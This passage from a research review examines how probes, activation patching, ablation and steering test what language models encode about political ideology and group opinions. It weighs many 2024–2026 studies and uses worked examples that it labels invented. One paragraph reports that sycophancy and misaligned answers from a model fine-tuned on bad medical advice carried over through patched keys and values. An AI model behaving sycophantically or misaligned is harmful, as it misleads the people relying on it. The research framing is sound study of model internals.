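| US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names in a non-political task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The probes worked less well for Europe, probably not because of the passage of time, given the results for the older Congresses. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that the European left-right scale may not fully match the American one. The party system probably matters too. In Congress, knowing which of the two parties someone belongs to is enough for a correlation of about 0.75, while the European members came from 15 countries and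 many national parties.

Nourji also ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted the scores. The rankings for Congress and for the European Parliament correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, so mostly the same heads are informative about both. These heads could still encode the American and European scales in different directions, because each head's output has 128 dimensions. One could test this by applying the American probes to the European members, as Kim and colleagues did with foreign parties.

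### What else a probe might pick up

A flexible probe can score well even if the activations contain little about the concept. Researchers check for this with a *control task*, in which they train the same kind of probe on labels that the activations shouldn't predict. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the DW-NOMINATE scores among the lawmakers, their best heads reached a correlation of about 0.15, roughly what chance would produce. With 276 lawmakers in each half, a head's average correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the highest of 1,024 heads would reach about 0.14. Nourji's probes also failed on shuffled scores.

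Passing this test doesn't show that a probe reads ideology itself. Shuffling also breaks the link between the activations and everything that correlates with ideology, including party, home state and reputation, so a probe that read only party membership would pass easily.

The last row of Nourji's table comes from a more demanding control. Nourji asked the models to reverse the characters in a politician's name, which has nothing to do with politics, and trained probes on those activations with the real scores. The best heads still reached 0.68 to 0.77, about what party membership alone could explain. The models evidently retrieve a politician's affiliation when they read the name, even when the task doesn't require it, so a probe can read information that is irrelevant to the task.

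Head rankings in this control correlated at only 0.48 to 0.62 with those from the political prompts. Nourji takes this as a sign that a political prompt adds something beyond the name. That is plausible, but the two prompts differ in many other ways. A cleaner control would keep the political prompt and train the probes to predict something non-political, such as the politicians' ages.

The main worry with probes trained on text is that they may pick up style rather than political position. Tam doesn't say whether the cross-validation kept all of a member's tweets in the same group. If it didn't, the probe could have learned to recognise individual members by their slogans or their states, and then been tested on those same members. The probes of Hu and colleagues may have learned how GPT-4o writes when it plays a left-wing or right-wing assistant, although their test on other statements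 makes this less of a concern.

Such an *out-of-domain test*, in which the probe is tested on material unlike its training data, is the best protection against this kind of shortcut. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, took it furthest with Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. A probe trained on lawmakers' names gave higher scores to the official portraits of more conservative members (a correlation of 0.54 over 550 portraits). It also worked on pictures members had posted on Twitter (0.58). But the model may have recognised some of the faces, in which case those portraits identified the lawmakers just as their names did.

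| Study | Control task | Out-of-domain test | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Passes with shuffled scores | Passes for US news outlets, mixed for foreign parties | Knowledge of who belongs to which side |
| Tam | None reported | None for the probe's accuracy | Topics and style of individual members |
| Hu and colleagues | None reported | Passes on quiz statements | GPT-4o's way of writing for each side |
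| Nourji | Passes with shuffled scores, but names alone score high | None, since each parliament got its own probes | Knowledge of who belongs to which side |

### Representing an ideology and leaning towards it

Even a probe that passed every test would show only that a model distinguishes liberal from conservative speakers or texts, which it must do to imitate both sides. Probes trained on politicians don't directly measure which side the model favours when the prompt doesn't specify a speaker.

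Kim and colleagues had each model write 90 essays on political topics without steering and applied the probes to every token. The average reading was slightly conservative in all three models, at 0.05 for Llama 2 and Vicuna and 0.14 for Mistral. Yet when the unsteered models completed sentences that began with "I believe that", GPT-4o rated their texts as liberal on average. These were different texts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be rash to infer from the probes that the models lean conservative. The probes' scale comes from prompts that end with a politician's name and "said that". In another kind of text, all activations may shift so that zero no longer marks the political centre.

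A simplified formula separates what a probe measures from what determines an answer. Take a question on whether to raise taxes on the rich, and let the logit gap in favour of raising them be

$$\text{gap} = b - w\,s$$

Here *s* is the activation's position on the left-right direction (negative for left) when the model reads the question. The weight *w* expresses how strongly later layers use that position, and *b* covers everything else, such as a preference for the letter "A" or a trained habit of neutrality. In the following invented models, a probe could predict lawmakers' scores equally well:

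| | Position *s* | Weight *w* | Everything else *b* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model 2 | +0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | −0.2 | −3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Model 4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Models 2, 3 and 4 all give the opposite answer to Model 1, each for a different reason. A probe could detect only Model 2's difference from Model 1, and only if a researcher applied it to the tax question itself. The probe's accuracy on lawmakers would be the same for all four models.

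Real models can differ the way Models 1 and 3 do. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper with the same main title as Nourji's, Zhang (2025) steered the three models that Nourji later probed, using directions from the same kind of probe, and had them label 240 political statements as liberal or conservative. When steered to the left, Llama 2 labelled more statements as conservative, as if the point it treated as the centre had moved, and Qwen 2.5 did the same in four of five settings. Llama 3.1 labelled more statements as liberal in four of five. The best heads in these models predict lawmakers' scores almost equally well (0.85, 0.83 and 0.88), yet steering has opposite effects on how the models label statements.

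Hu and colleagues may have seen an effect of the last term, *b*. They steered Mistral 7B to the right, gave it a statement in favour of taxing the rich, and asked about the social impact. The logit lens showed "negative" among the leading candidates for the next word until the last two layers, where "subject", probably the start of "subjective", replaced it.

Similar probe accuracy in two models rules out only the simple explanation that their answers differ because one of them lacks a readable left-right distinction. Even a large difference in accuracy may have little to do with expressed attitudes. Llama 3.1 scored much higher than Llama 2 on the European Parliament (0.67 against 0.42), which could help it imitate European politicians but does not show how it would itself answer questions about European policy.

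To explain those answers, researchers would have to read the activations on the same survey prompts that produced them, in the same language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) studied eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that the language alone shifted their scores, especially on economic issues. Researchers would also need a reference point for the activations. They could add a liberal or a conservative speaker to the same prompt and see where the model's default state falls between the two, or they could train probes to predict opinion distributions instead of politicians' scores.

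## Testing whether an internal state causes the answer

In the tax example, a probe predicted lawmakers' scores equally well in all four invented models, although their later layers used the left-right position differently. A researcher can detect that difference only by changing an activation and checking whether the answer changes. Patching, ablation and steering are all ways to do this, but each needs a different comparison.

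### Patching a survey answer

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, the *donor* and the *original*, and copies an activation from the donor run to the same layer and token position in the original run. The activation can be the whole residual stream at that position, the output of a feed-forward layer or the output of one attention head. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream and then testing smaller parts.

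The comparison needs both unmodified runs. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, use the logit gap between the two answers to calculate the share of the effect that a patch recovers:

$$R = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{patched}} - \text{gap}_{\text{original}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{donor}} - \text{gap}_{\text{original}}}$$

If *R* is 0, the patch changed nothing, and if it is 1, the patch fully reproduced the donor's gap.

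Suppose a researcher puts a sentence about a recession before the democracy question in the original prompt, and a sentence of equal length about a rigged election in the donor prompt. "A" again stands for a good democracy. All numbers in this table are invented:

| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | Gap | Probability of A or B | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (recession) | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 95% | 0 |
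| Donor (election) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 98% | 1 |
| Original with donor's activation | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 97% | 0.7 |
| Original with a random vector | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0.5 |

The donor's activation moves the gap by 0.4 − (−1.0) = 1.4, out of a possible 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0, so it recovers 70% of the effect. The random vector scores 50% only because it breaks the model, which then gives both letters almost no probability. To avoid this mistake, Thavarasa and Sukumar count a changed answer only if the two options together keep at least 30% of the probability.

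The researcher should also patch in the other direction. Suppose copying the recession activation into the election run lowers the gap from 1.0 to 0.6. *R* is then (0.6 − 1.0) / (−1.0 − 1.0), or 20%. The election activation is enough to produce most of the effect, but the model doesn't depend on it much, probably because other parts carry the same information. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the two directions often give different results. If either of two heads can produce an answer alone, copying one from the donor produces the answer, but disrupting one does nothing. If the answer needs both heads, copying one does nothing, but disrupting one removes the answer.

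Patching can only reveal the effect of something that differs between the two prompts. Patching between the recession and election prompts shows where in the model the opening sentence matters. Patching between prompts that assign the model different identities, as in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), shows where the identity matters. Neither comparison would detect a preference for democracy that is the same in both runs.

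On a multiple-choice question, a patch may also carry over the answer letter rather than the preference. Thavarasa and Sukumar separated judging a condition from choosing the output word in three Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, using rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Some donor prompts reversed the rule, so the same fact led to the other word. In Gemma 3 4B, patches at the final position carried over whether the number was greater than five in layers 20 to 22, and the word itself from layer 23 on.

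A survey researcher could make the same distinction by swapping the options in the donor prompt. If the patch carries a preference for democracy, it should then make the model more likely to choose whichever letter stands for democracy in the original prompt. If it carries the letter "B", it should make the model more likely to choose "B" regardless of what "B" stands for.

### Patching between two versions of a model

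The donor can also be another model that reads the same prompt, which *Weight Patching* (2026) calls cross-model activation patching. This is the most direct test of why two models disagree. If patching in the donor's activation moves the other model's answer most of the way to the donor's answer, the disagreement was already present at that layer and position.

The test works for a base model and its instruct version because post-training starts from the base model's weights. A direction in the residual stream usually keeps roughly the same meaning in both. Unrelated models have no such common coordinates. To see why, imagine rotating a model's residual stream with a matrix *Q*. Every part that used to write *x* now writes *Qx*, and every part that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation:

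$$Q^\top (Qx) = x$$

Normalisation aside, rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match changes nearly every number in the stream but leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Two models trained separately are therefore unlikely to end up with the same rotation. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both use 4,096 numbers per position, so software would copy an activation from one to the other without an error, but the copied numbers would be meaningless in the receiving model.

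Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, checked that different versions of the same model were compatible. One check measured how similarly the two versions arrange the same inputs, but that measure ignores rotations, so it can't rule out the problem above. In a more relevant check, Laubrock joined the early layers of one version to the later layers of the other and tested how well the combined model still predicted text.

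Laubrock then asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. In OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuning on example dialogues had changed the answers. From the middle layers on, activations at the positions after the text (the question and the answer cue) transferred this change from one version to the other, but activations at the text itself did not. This difference is partly unavoidable, because in the last layers only the final position can affect the answer. In the middle layers, it suggests that training had changed how the model used its representation of the text more than the representation itself.

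In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three instruct models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. They then exchanged only the keys and values that attention heads read from earlier positions. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the original model with the keys and values. Dispositions such as sycophancy also transferred to a substantial degree, but skills such as extracting data from text mostly did not.

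A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model never did. When the original was given the fine-tuned version's keys and values, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, two-thirds of the difference. Giving the fine-tuned version the original's keys and values removed most of the learned habits and dispositions. *Representational Inertia* (2026) also reports that activations from the base model can reverse fine-tuned behaviour.

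Expressed attitudes probably resemble dispositions more than skills, so there is some reason to expect them to transfer too. However, Loos and Eberle mainly used a light form of fine-tuning. Heavier training made the models less dependent on the stored keys and values, and commercial post-training is much heavier.

### Ablation and components that compensate

Ablation needs no donor. To remove a direction from an activation *x*, the researcher subtracts the part of *x* that lies along it:

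$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

Here *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. The baseline is the unmodified model on the same prompt. Ideally, there is also a run that removes a random direction instead of *v*, as in Armstrong's experiment on earlier answers.

Setting activations to 0 can create a state that the model never produces itself, for example if its activations along *v* always lie between 4 and 6. Replacing them with their average of 5 disturbs the model less. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, partly because ablation can create such states and partly because it disrupts everything a component does, including tasks unrelated to the question.

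Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other heads sometimes take over when a researcher disables one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit gap would then appear to add only 0.3. This could distort a comparison between models. If the same kind of head adds 1.0 in two models but only one has backups, ablation would make the head look more than three times as important in the model without backups.

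Researchers can reduce this problem by ablating the likely backups at the same time, or by calculating what the head adds to the logits before they remove it. An ablation that changes the answer is fairly good evidence that the component matters, provided random ablations don't do the same. Because backups can hide a component's effect, an ablation that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

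### Steering on the Political Compass Test

In the formula gap = *b* − *ws*, a probe estimates the political position *s*, but steering can measure the weight *w*. A small push along the probe's direction changes *s*, and *w* can be calculated from the resulting change in the gap. Raising *s* by 0.1 would lower the gap by 0.3 in Model 1, raise it by 0.3 in Model 3 and leave it unchanged in Model 4.

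*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* applied much larger pushes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers first trained a probe on each attention head's output to distinguish liberal from conservative texts, using 1,280 examples of each. The most accurate probe, on a head in layer 30 of 32, was right 90% of the time. Accuracy passed 80% in layers 11 and 13 and in several of the last layers. Kim and colleagues had found that steering such late layers did almost nothing in Llama 2, so the late heads may not be the ones that matter most for the answer.

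They then steered the 256 most accurate heads, a quarter of the total, by changing each head's output *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \sigma\, v$$

The direction *v* points from the head's average output for one side's texts to its average output for the other side's. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along *v*, and α sets the strength. With α = 25, the model's position on the Political Compass Test moved to the intended side for all 11 English phrasings of the prompt. The same directions, derived from English texts, also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model seems to encode political sides similarly across these languages.

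The paper plots these shifts without giving their size, so they are hard to compare with the effects of wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that instruction phrasing and answer format each shifted economic scores significantly in most models. The economic score is based on only 18 questions, so a few changed answers can move it noticeably.

Steering also made many answers outside English unusable. These are the average numbers of refusals and irrelevant answers among the 62 statements, at α = 25:

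| Language | Unsteered | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When the researchers steered the Turkish answers towards the liberal side, fewer than half were usable, so the shift could partly reflect which statements the model still answered. The researchers suggest that the languages differ because the model was trained on different amounts of data in each. That doesn't readily explain why Slovenian answers stayed as usable as English ones, or why Turkish answers became less usable when steered in one direction and Romanian answers when steered in the other.

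### Labelling, voting and rewriting

Zhang tested whether political directions affect three other tasks in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In the first task, the models labelled statements as liberal or conservative, and steering usually had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 from its effect on the other two models.

In a 2026 thesis that extends this work, Zhang suggests that post-training merged Llama 3.1's own political position with its perception of bias. The steering results leave this uncertain. The correlation between steering strength and the average label was 0.88 with 8 steered heads, −0.55 with 32 and 0.94 with 64. Each correlation comes from only seven strengths, so −0.55 could easily be noise. Correlation also measures how steadily the labels moved rather than how far, so even a tiny shift can produce a value near 1.

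For the voting task, Zhang asked each model to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". All three models favoured Biden when answering as a liberal, at every steering strength. When answering as a conservative, Llama 3.1 and Qwen moved slightly but inconsistently towards Trump when steered to the right, whereas Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden.

Zhang's conference paper concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. The thesis adds that the persona in the prompt may overpower the steering, and that post-training may favour answers associated with Biden. A simpler explanation for the liberal persona's result is that whom a liberal would vote for is close to a factual question, which a model could answer correctly whatever its own political lean. Leaving out the persona would better test the model's expressed attitude.

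In the third task, the models had to rewrite political statements neutrally. A strong push to the left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression", while an equally strong push to the right produced text that soon became incoherent. The same kind of direction can thus greatly change the language of a text while barely affecting a simulated vote. Kim and colleagues measured effects on essays, which are therefore weak evidence of effects on survey answers.

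### How strong a push can be

The multilingual study is open to the objection that a strong enough push can produce an attitude the model would never express by itself. If the study's σ is calculated over equal numbers of liberal and conservative texts together, the averages for the two groups can be at most 2σ apart, because the distance between them contributes to σ. A push of 25σ would then be at least 12 times that distance. Such a push shows that these heads can change the answers, but it gives little evidence about whether ordinary differences along the direction do.

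The obvious remedy is to use smaller pushes. Laubrock mainly used steps of two standard deviations, measured within each group of texts, and recorded how many of the shifted activations stayed within the range that the model produces naturally. Laubrock also pushed in both directions and took half the difference between the two effects:

$$\text{directional effect} = \frac{\Delta_{+} - \Delta_{-}}{2}$$

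Suppose pushing a model's internal state to the left widens the gap between its support for a tax and its opposition by 0.3, and an equal push to the right lowers that gap by 1.5. The directional effect is (0.3 + 1.5)/2 = 0.9. The average of the two changes, −0.6, is a shift that occurs whichever way the state is pushed. If the study had tested only the push to the right, the whole 1.5 would have looked like a political effect.

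Random directions provide another check, but a single random direction isn't enough. In a story-writing experiment with an OLMo model, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 7 to 8 percentage points at two of the higher strengths. The intended direction had a much larger effect. At the lower of these strengths, it raised the share by 24 points relative to the random direction, and its opposite lowered the share by 18. A weaker effect could have been hard to distinguish from the disturbance that a push in any direction causes.

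Laubrock therefore compared each direction with 100 others. Fifty were chosen at random from the directions along which the activations vary most, and the other fifty were differences between random halves of the texts. If the tested direction has a larger effect than all 100, its *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The controls must also match the tested direction in strength, measured either by the length of the push or by its size relative to the normal variation along each direction. If activations typically vary by 10 units along one direction and by 1 unit along another, a push of 10 units is ordinary for the first and extreme for the second. Laubrock ran the controls both ways. The multilingual study reports no controls with random directions, so some of its effect could come simply from disturbing the activations, although that wouldn't easily explain why the answers shifted as intended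 each time.

The most informative push for explaining why two models differ is one as large as the difference between their positions. In the tax example, Model 1 had a political position of −0.2 and a gap of 0.7, and Model 2 had a position of +0.2 and a gap of −0.5. A push of +0.4 in Model 1 should lower its gap by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, to −0.5, the same as Model 2's. If it did, the difference in position would be enough to explain the disagreement. If Model 1 needed a push ten times as large to give Model 2's answer, most of the disagreement would have to come from something else. For real models, this test requires positions on a comparable scale, which is difficult when the models come from different developers.

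### Steering failures on individual questions

The average effect of steering can hide many failures. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun used 250 questions to compute a steering direction, subtracting the activations for the answer without the behaviour from those for the answer with it. Braun then measured how steering changed the logit gap between the two answers on 500 other questions per set.

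Steering moved the gap the right way on average, but it moved it the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and a direction with no consistent effect would be expected to give 50%. The count treats a change of −0.01 the same as one of −3, so it may exaggerate the problem somewhat. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average gain was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, yet the gap still moved the wrong way on 10% to 23% of the questions.

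Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations were far apart relative to their spread. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple for some behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the distance between the groups had almost no relation to steering success across 50 behaviours (R² = 0.002). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the second study didn't divide the distance by the spread, and it scored the text the model wrote rather than its logits.

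Braun also derived directions for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The directions worked about equally well on average, although some pairs were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity of 0.07). So a direction that steers well isn't necessarily the one the model normally uses. The same caution applies to steering with features that a crosscoder finds in only one of two models.

If political directions are similarly unreliable, steering with one could move a model's average survey score to the left but its answer to the democracy question to the right. To explain the answer to a particular question, researchers would have to steer the model on that question, in several wordings and with the options in both orders. For a whole survey, they should report both the average score and the share of answers that moved the wrong way.

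## What models encode about opinions and what they answer

Steering shows how far a direction can push an answer, but not how much of what a model encodes about people's opinions normally affects its answers. To study this, researchers in two 2026 papers asked models to answer as members of a group, such as Republicans or people with low incomes. They compared the models' activations and answers with the same survey data from real members of these groups.

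Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, distinguishes three properties of the information a model encodes about groups' opinions. It is *readable* if a probe can predict each group's answers from the activations. It is *faithfully arranged* if groups that answer alike in surveys also have similar activations. It is *causally used* if the model's answers depend on it. Information can be readable without being faithfully arranged, because a probe can rely on a few small differences that hardly affect the overall distances between groups. Neither property guarantees that later layers use the information.

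### Predicting how a group answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained probes on a language model's internal representations to predict how 22 demographic groups would answer questions on a wide range of topics. The probes' predictions matched the groups' real answer distributions 52% to 66% better than the model's own next-token probabilities did.

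Papernotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives more detail but calls for some caution. For instance, it gives two different counts of the questions. According to the summary, the models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, and the questions came from Pew surveys. Each prompt named a group, followed by a question. The researchers named the group in the three ways that Santurkar and colleagues introduced: as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, as a free-text reply to a biographical question, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group.

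The probe turns the residual stream *x* at a given layer into a probability for each option *k*:

$$\hat\pi[k] = \frac{\exp(\theta_k \cdot x)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\theta_{k'} \cdot x)}$$

Each θ is a vector of 4,096 weights, so a question with two options needs only 8,192. The researchers fitted the probes on some questions and tested them on others. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the group's real distribution π and the prediction:

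$$KL(\pi, \hat\pi) = \sum_k \pi[k] \log \frac{\pi[k]}{\hat\pi[k]}$$

In Llama, the probes' error was 66% lower than the error of the model's own answers on questions with two options and 52% lower on questions with three. The reductions were similar for Mistral (67% and 50%) and larger for Vicuna (82% and 71%). Non-linear probes did no better. The probes achieved at least 85% of the improvement from a light form of fine-tuning, with 278 times fewer trained parameters. This is presumably why Jahanparast and colleagues describe probing as nearly 300 times cheaper, although a researcher still has to run the whole model to get the activations.

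These percentages are hard to interpret, because KL divergence heavily penalises overconfident predictions. Suppose 60% of a group choose "a good democracy" over "a strong economy", and the model gives democracy 95%:

| Prediction for democracy | KL divergence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (model's answer) | 0.556 | |
| 85% | 0.183 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.020 | 96% |

A probe that predicts 85% cuts the error by two-thirds but is still 25 points off. Predicting an even split uses no information about the group or the question but has a much smaller error. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from less extreme predictions rather than from information about opinions.

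Something similar happens when researchers ask a model to write down percentages, which *Survey Response Generation* found more accurate than first-token probabilities. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already reported that models describe a group's opinions better than they reproduce them by sampling answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared written percentages with the probabilities of the answer letters in three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, using World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well they matched the human answers, the written percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the letter probabilities 0.77 to 0.80.

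However, the most likely answer was about equally accurate under both methods. The written percentages did better mainly because they were more spread out, as people's answers are. When the prompt named no country, one OLMo model's written percentages matched Mongolia's answers second best among the 66 countries, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolia's answers being almost evenly spread.

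When the prompt named a country, the two methods also differed on the most likely answer for 37% of questions. So a model's description of a country's opinions can differ from the answers it gives on that country's behalf.

### The unembedding gap

Jahanparast and colleagues found that information about opinions emerges rapidly in the middle layers. According to Papernotes, this happens at about layers 10 to 15 of 32, and the information isn't lost afterwards, since probes on the last layer did as well as the best ones. Only the unembedding lies between that layer and the answer, so the researchers identify it as the source of the gap. When they fine-tuned the unembedding alone, Llama's error fell by 62% on questions with two options and by 46% on questions with three, nearly as much as with probes.

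At the last layer, the model computes its own answer with the same formula as the probe (normalisation aside), but uses the unembedding's vector for each option's letter in place of θ<sub>k</sub>. The probe learned its vectors from survey data, while the model learned the unembedding's vectors by predicting all kinds of text. The gap therefore means that other vectors would predict survey answers better than the unembedding's do.

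This shows where researchers can close the gap, but not necessarily where it begins. The unembedding has a single vector for "A", whatever "A" stands for, so it relies on earlier attention heads to link the favoured option to its letter. If those heads never do this for the group's opinion, the direction of the "A" vector carries no information about that opinion. New vectors would then bypass a failure in earlier layers rather than correct one in the unembedding. The new vectors can also learn regularities in the survey data, such as how evenly people usually divide.

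Another possibility is that the letter direction contains the right information but has a constant offset. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found this on a task with right answers. Qwen3 0.6B was asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time.

A probe on the activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The gap between the logits of "YES" and "NO" also separated them well, with an AUC of 0.89, but the average gap was 4.6 standard deviations toward "YES". Subtracting one constant from the gap, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe barely improved on the logit gap (AUC of 0.989 against 0.980).

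If opinion questions worked the same way, adding one constant per answer letter would close much of the gap, and researchers wouldn't need access to the model's internals. Nobody seems to have tested this on survey answers. Robbani tried a related correction, dividing the logits by a fitted temperature, which barely reduced the error (from 0.300 to 0.298 for groups defined by age and party). But a temperature can only make the answer probabilities more or less extreme, so it can't remove a preference for "A". Fine-tuning the whole unembedding doesn't show whether constants would be enough either, because it could correct an offset as well as a wrong direction.

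### Comparing distances between groups

Robbani asked whether a model arranges groups the way their real answers do. The study used 169 groups defined by two attributes each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, with answers from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. They came from six pairs of attributes, for example age and party, and each had at least 30 respondents. The survey distance between groups *i* and *j* is

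$$D^{\text{real}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|} \sum_{q \in Q_{ij}} WD\left(p_i^{(q)}, p_j^{(q)}\right)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is group *i*'s answer distribution on question *q*, and *Q<sub>ij</sub>* contains up to 300 questions that both groups answered. *WD* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For example, shifting 20% of the answers one option up the scale gives a distance of 0.2, and shifting them two options gives 0.4.

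For each group, Robbani gave Mistral 7B (the base model) a short prompt that stated the two attributes and asked no opinion question. Robbani recorded activations at 1,089 places in the network: the residual stream at 33 depths, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. The distance between two groups at one of these places, ℓ, is the cosine distance between their activations. Robbani then correlated the two sets of distances, using only pairs of groups defined by the same attributes *t*:

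$$\rho_{\ell,t} = \text{Spearman}\left(\{D^{\text{real}}_{ij}\}_{i<j\in t},\; \{D^{\ell}_{ij}\}_{i<j\in t}\right)$$

If the distances between three groups are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in the survey and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in the model, ρ is 1 because the pairs are in the same order. ρ ignores the size of the distances, so a model can rank them correctly and still barely separate the groups. In the residual stream at layer 17, for example, groups defined by the same attributes were at most 0.12 apart, while perpendicular vectors would be 1 apart.

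The best of 1,024 heads will match the survey well partly by chance. Robbani corrected for this by using some of the prompts or groups to choose heads and the rest to score them. The corrected correlations reached 0.63 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race with religion. Attention heads usually matched the survey better than the residual stream did, perhaps because the residual stream sums the contributions of many components.

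Head 16 in layer 11 tracked all six pairs of attributes, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.67. Robbani first noticed it because it kept appearing among the best heads, and then used the same data to confirm the finding.

Some of the match comes from the words in the prompt, because groups with similar labels, such as "18–29" and "30–49", also tend to have similar opinions. Robbani controlled for this by measuring the labels' similarity with a small text encoder. With this control, the head's correlation for education with income fell from 0.67 to 0.35, but the correlations remained significant for every pair of attributes except race with religion.

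The result also appeared in Qwen3-8B-Base, where the corrected correlations were 0.37 to 0.58 for five of the six pairs, with race and religion again the exception. In Qwen, a head in layer 33 of 36 had the general role that the layer 11 head has in Mistral. Robbani ran the patching experiments, which test causal use, only on Mistral, so this replication covers only how the model arranges groups.

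### Changing the identity in the prompt

Robbani first replaced the entire identity in the prompt, for example group A with group B, and measured how much closer the model's answer came to B's real answers:

$$\text{shift} = WD(\hat p_A, p_B) - WD(\hat p_B, p_B)$$

The hats mark the model's predictions, taken from the probabilities of the answer letters. The new identity shifted these predictions by about 0.004 on average, under 2% of the model's average error of about 0.37. In one example, 18–29-year-olds and 50–64-year-olds differed by 11 points in the survey, but swapping the two age groups moved the model's prediction by only 1.7 points.

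This formula counts only movement towards the survey answers. Suppose group B divides evenly on a question, and the model gives democracy 70% for group A and 30% for group B. Both predictions are 20 points from group B's 50%, so the shift is zero even though the answer moved by 40 points. The small average therefore shows that identity hardly made the answers more accurate, but the answers could still have moved substantially.

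The figure also depends on the questions and the attributes. On another set of questions the average was 3.2%, and for race with political ideology it was 9.2%. Mistral's instruct version averaged 3.9%.

Next, Robbani patched activations from one group's prompt into another's. The patch replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer at the token that stated the identity, so the change could affect everything after it. There were 12 pairs of groups for each pair of attributes, with 20 questions each. The table shows the results for layer 11, which Robbani had chosen because of the head described above:

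| Attributes | Best head, corrected ρ | Layer 11 head, ρ without question | Layer 11 head, ρ with question | Identity swap, % of error | Patch at layer 11, *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2.6% | 0.022 |
| Education, income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| Religion, party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Race, party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 3.6% | 0.11 |
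| Race, ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 9.2% | 0.002 |
| Race, religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 1.2% | 0.27 |

Only the effect for race with ideology remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although these attributes have one of the weakest correlations with the survey. The patch recovered 42% of the shift that a full identity swap produces for race with ideology, and 41% for age with party. Both effects are tiny in absolute terms. The effect for age with party, 0.0067, is like moving two-thirds of one percent of the answers by one option.

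Robbani concludes that how faithfully a model arranges groups does not determine how much its answers depend on them. The evidence supports this for Mistral, but the contrast between attributes is less certain than it looks. Each test used only 12 pairs of groups, so some effects may have been too small to detect. Education with income had the largest raw shift, but the shift varied too much between pairs to be significant. Patching one layer can also miss information that several layers carry.

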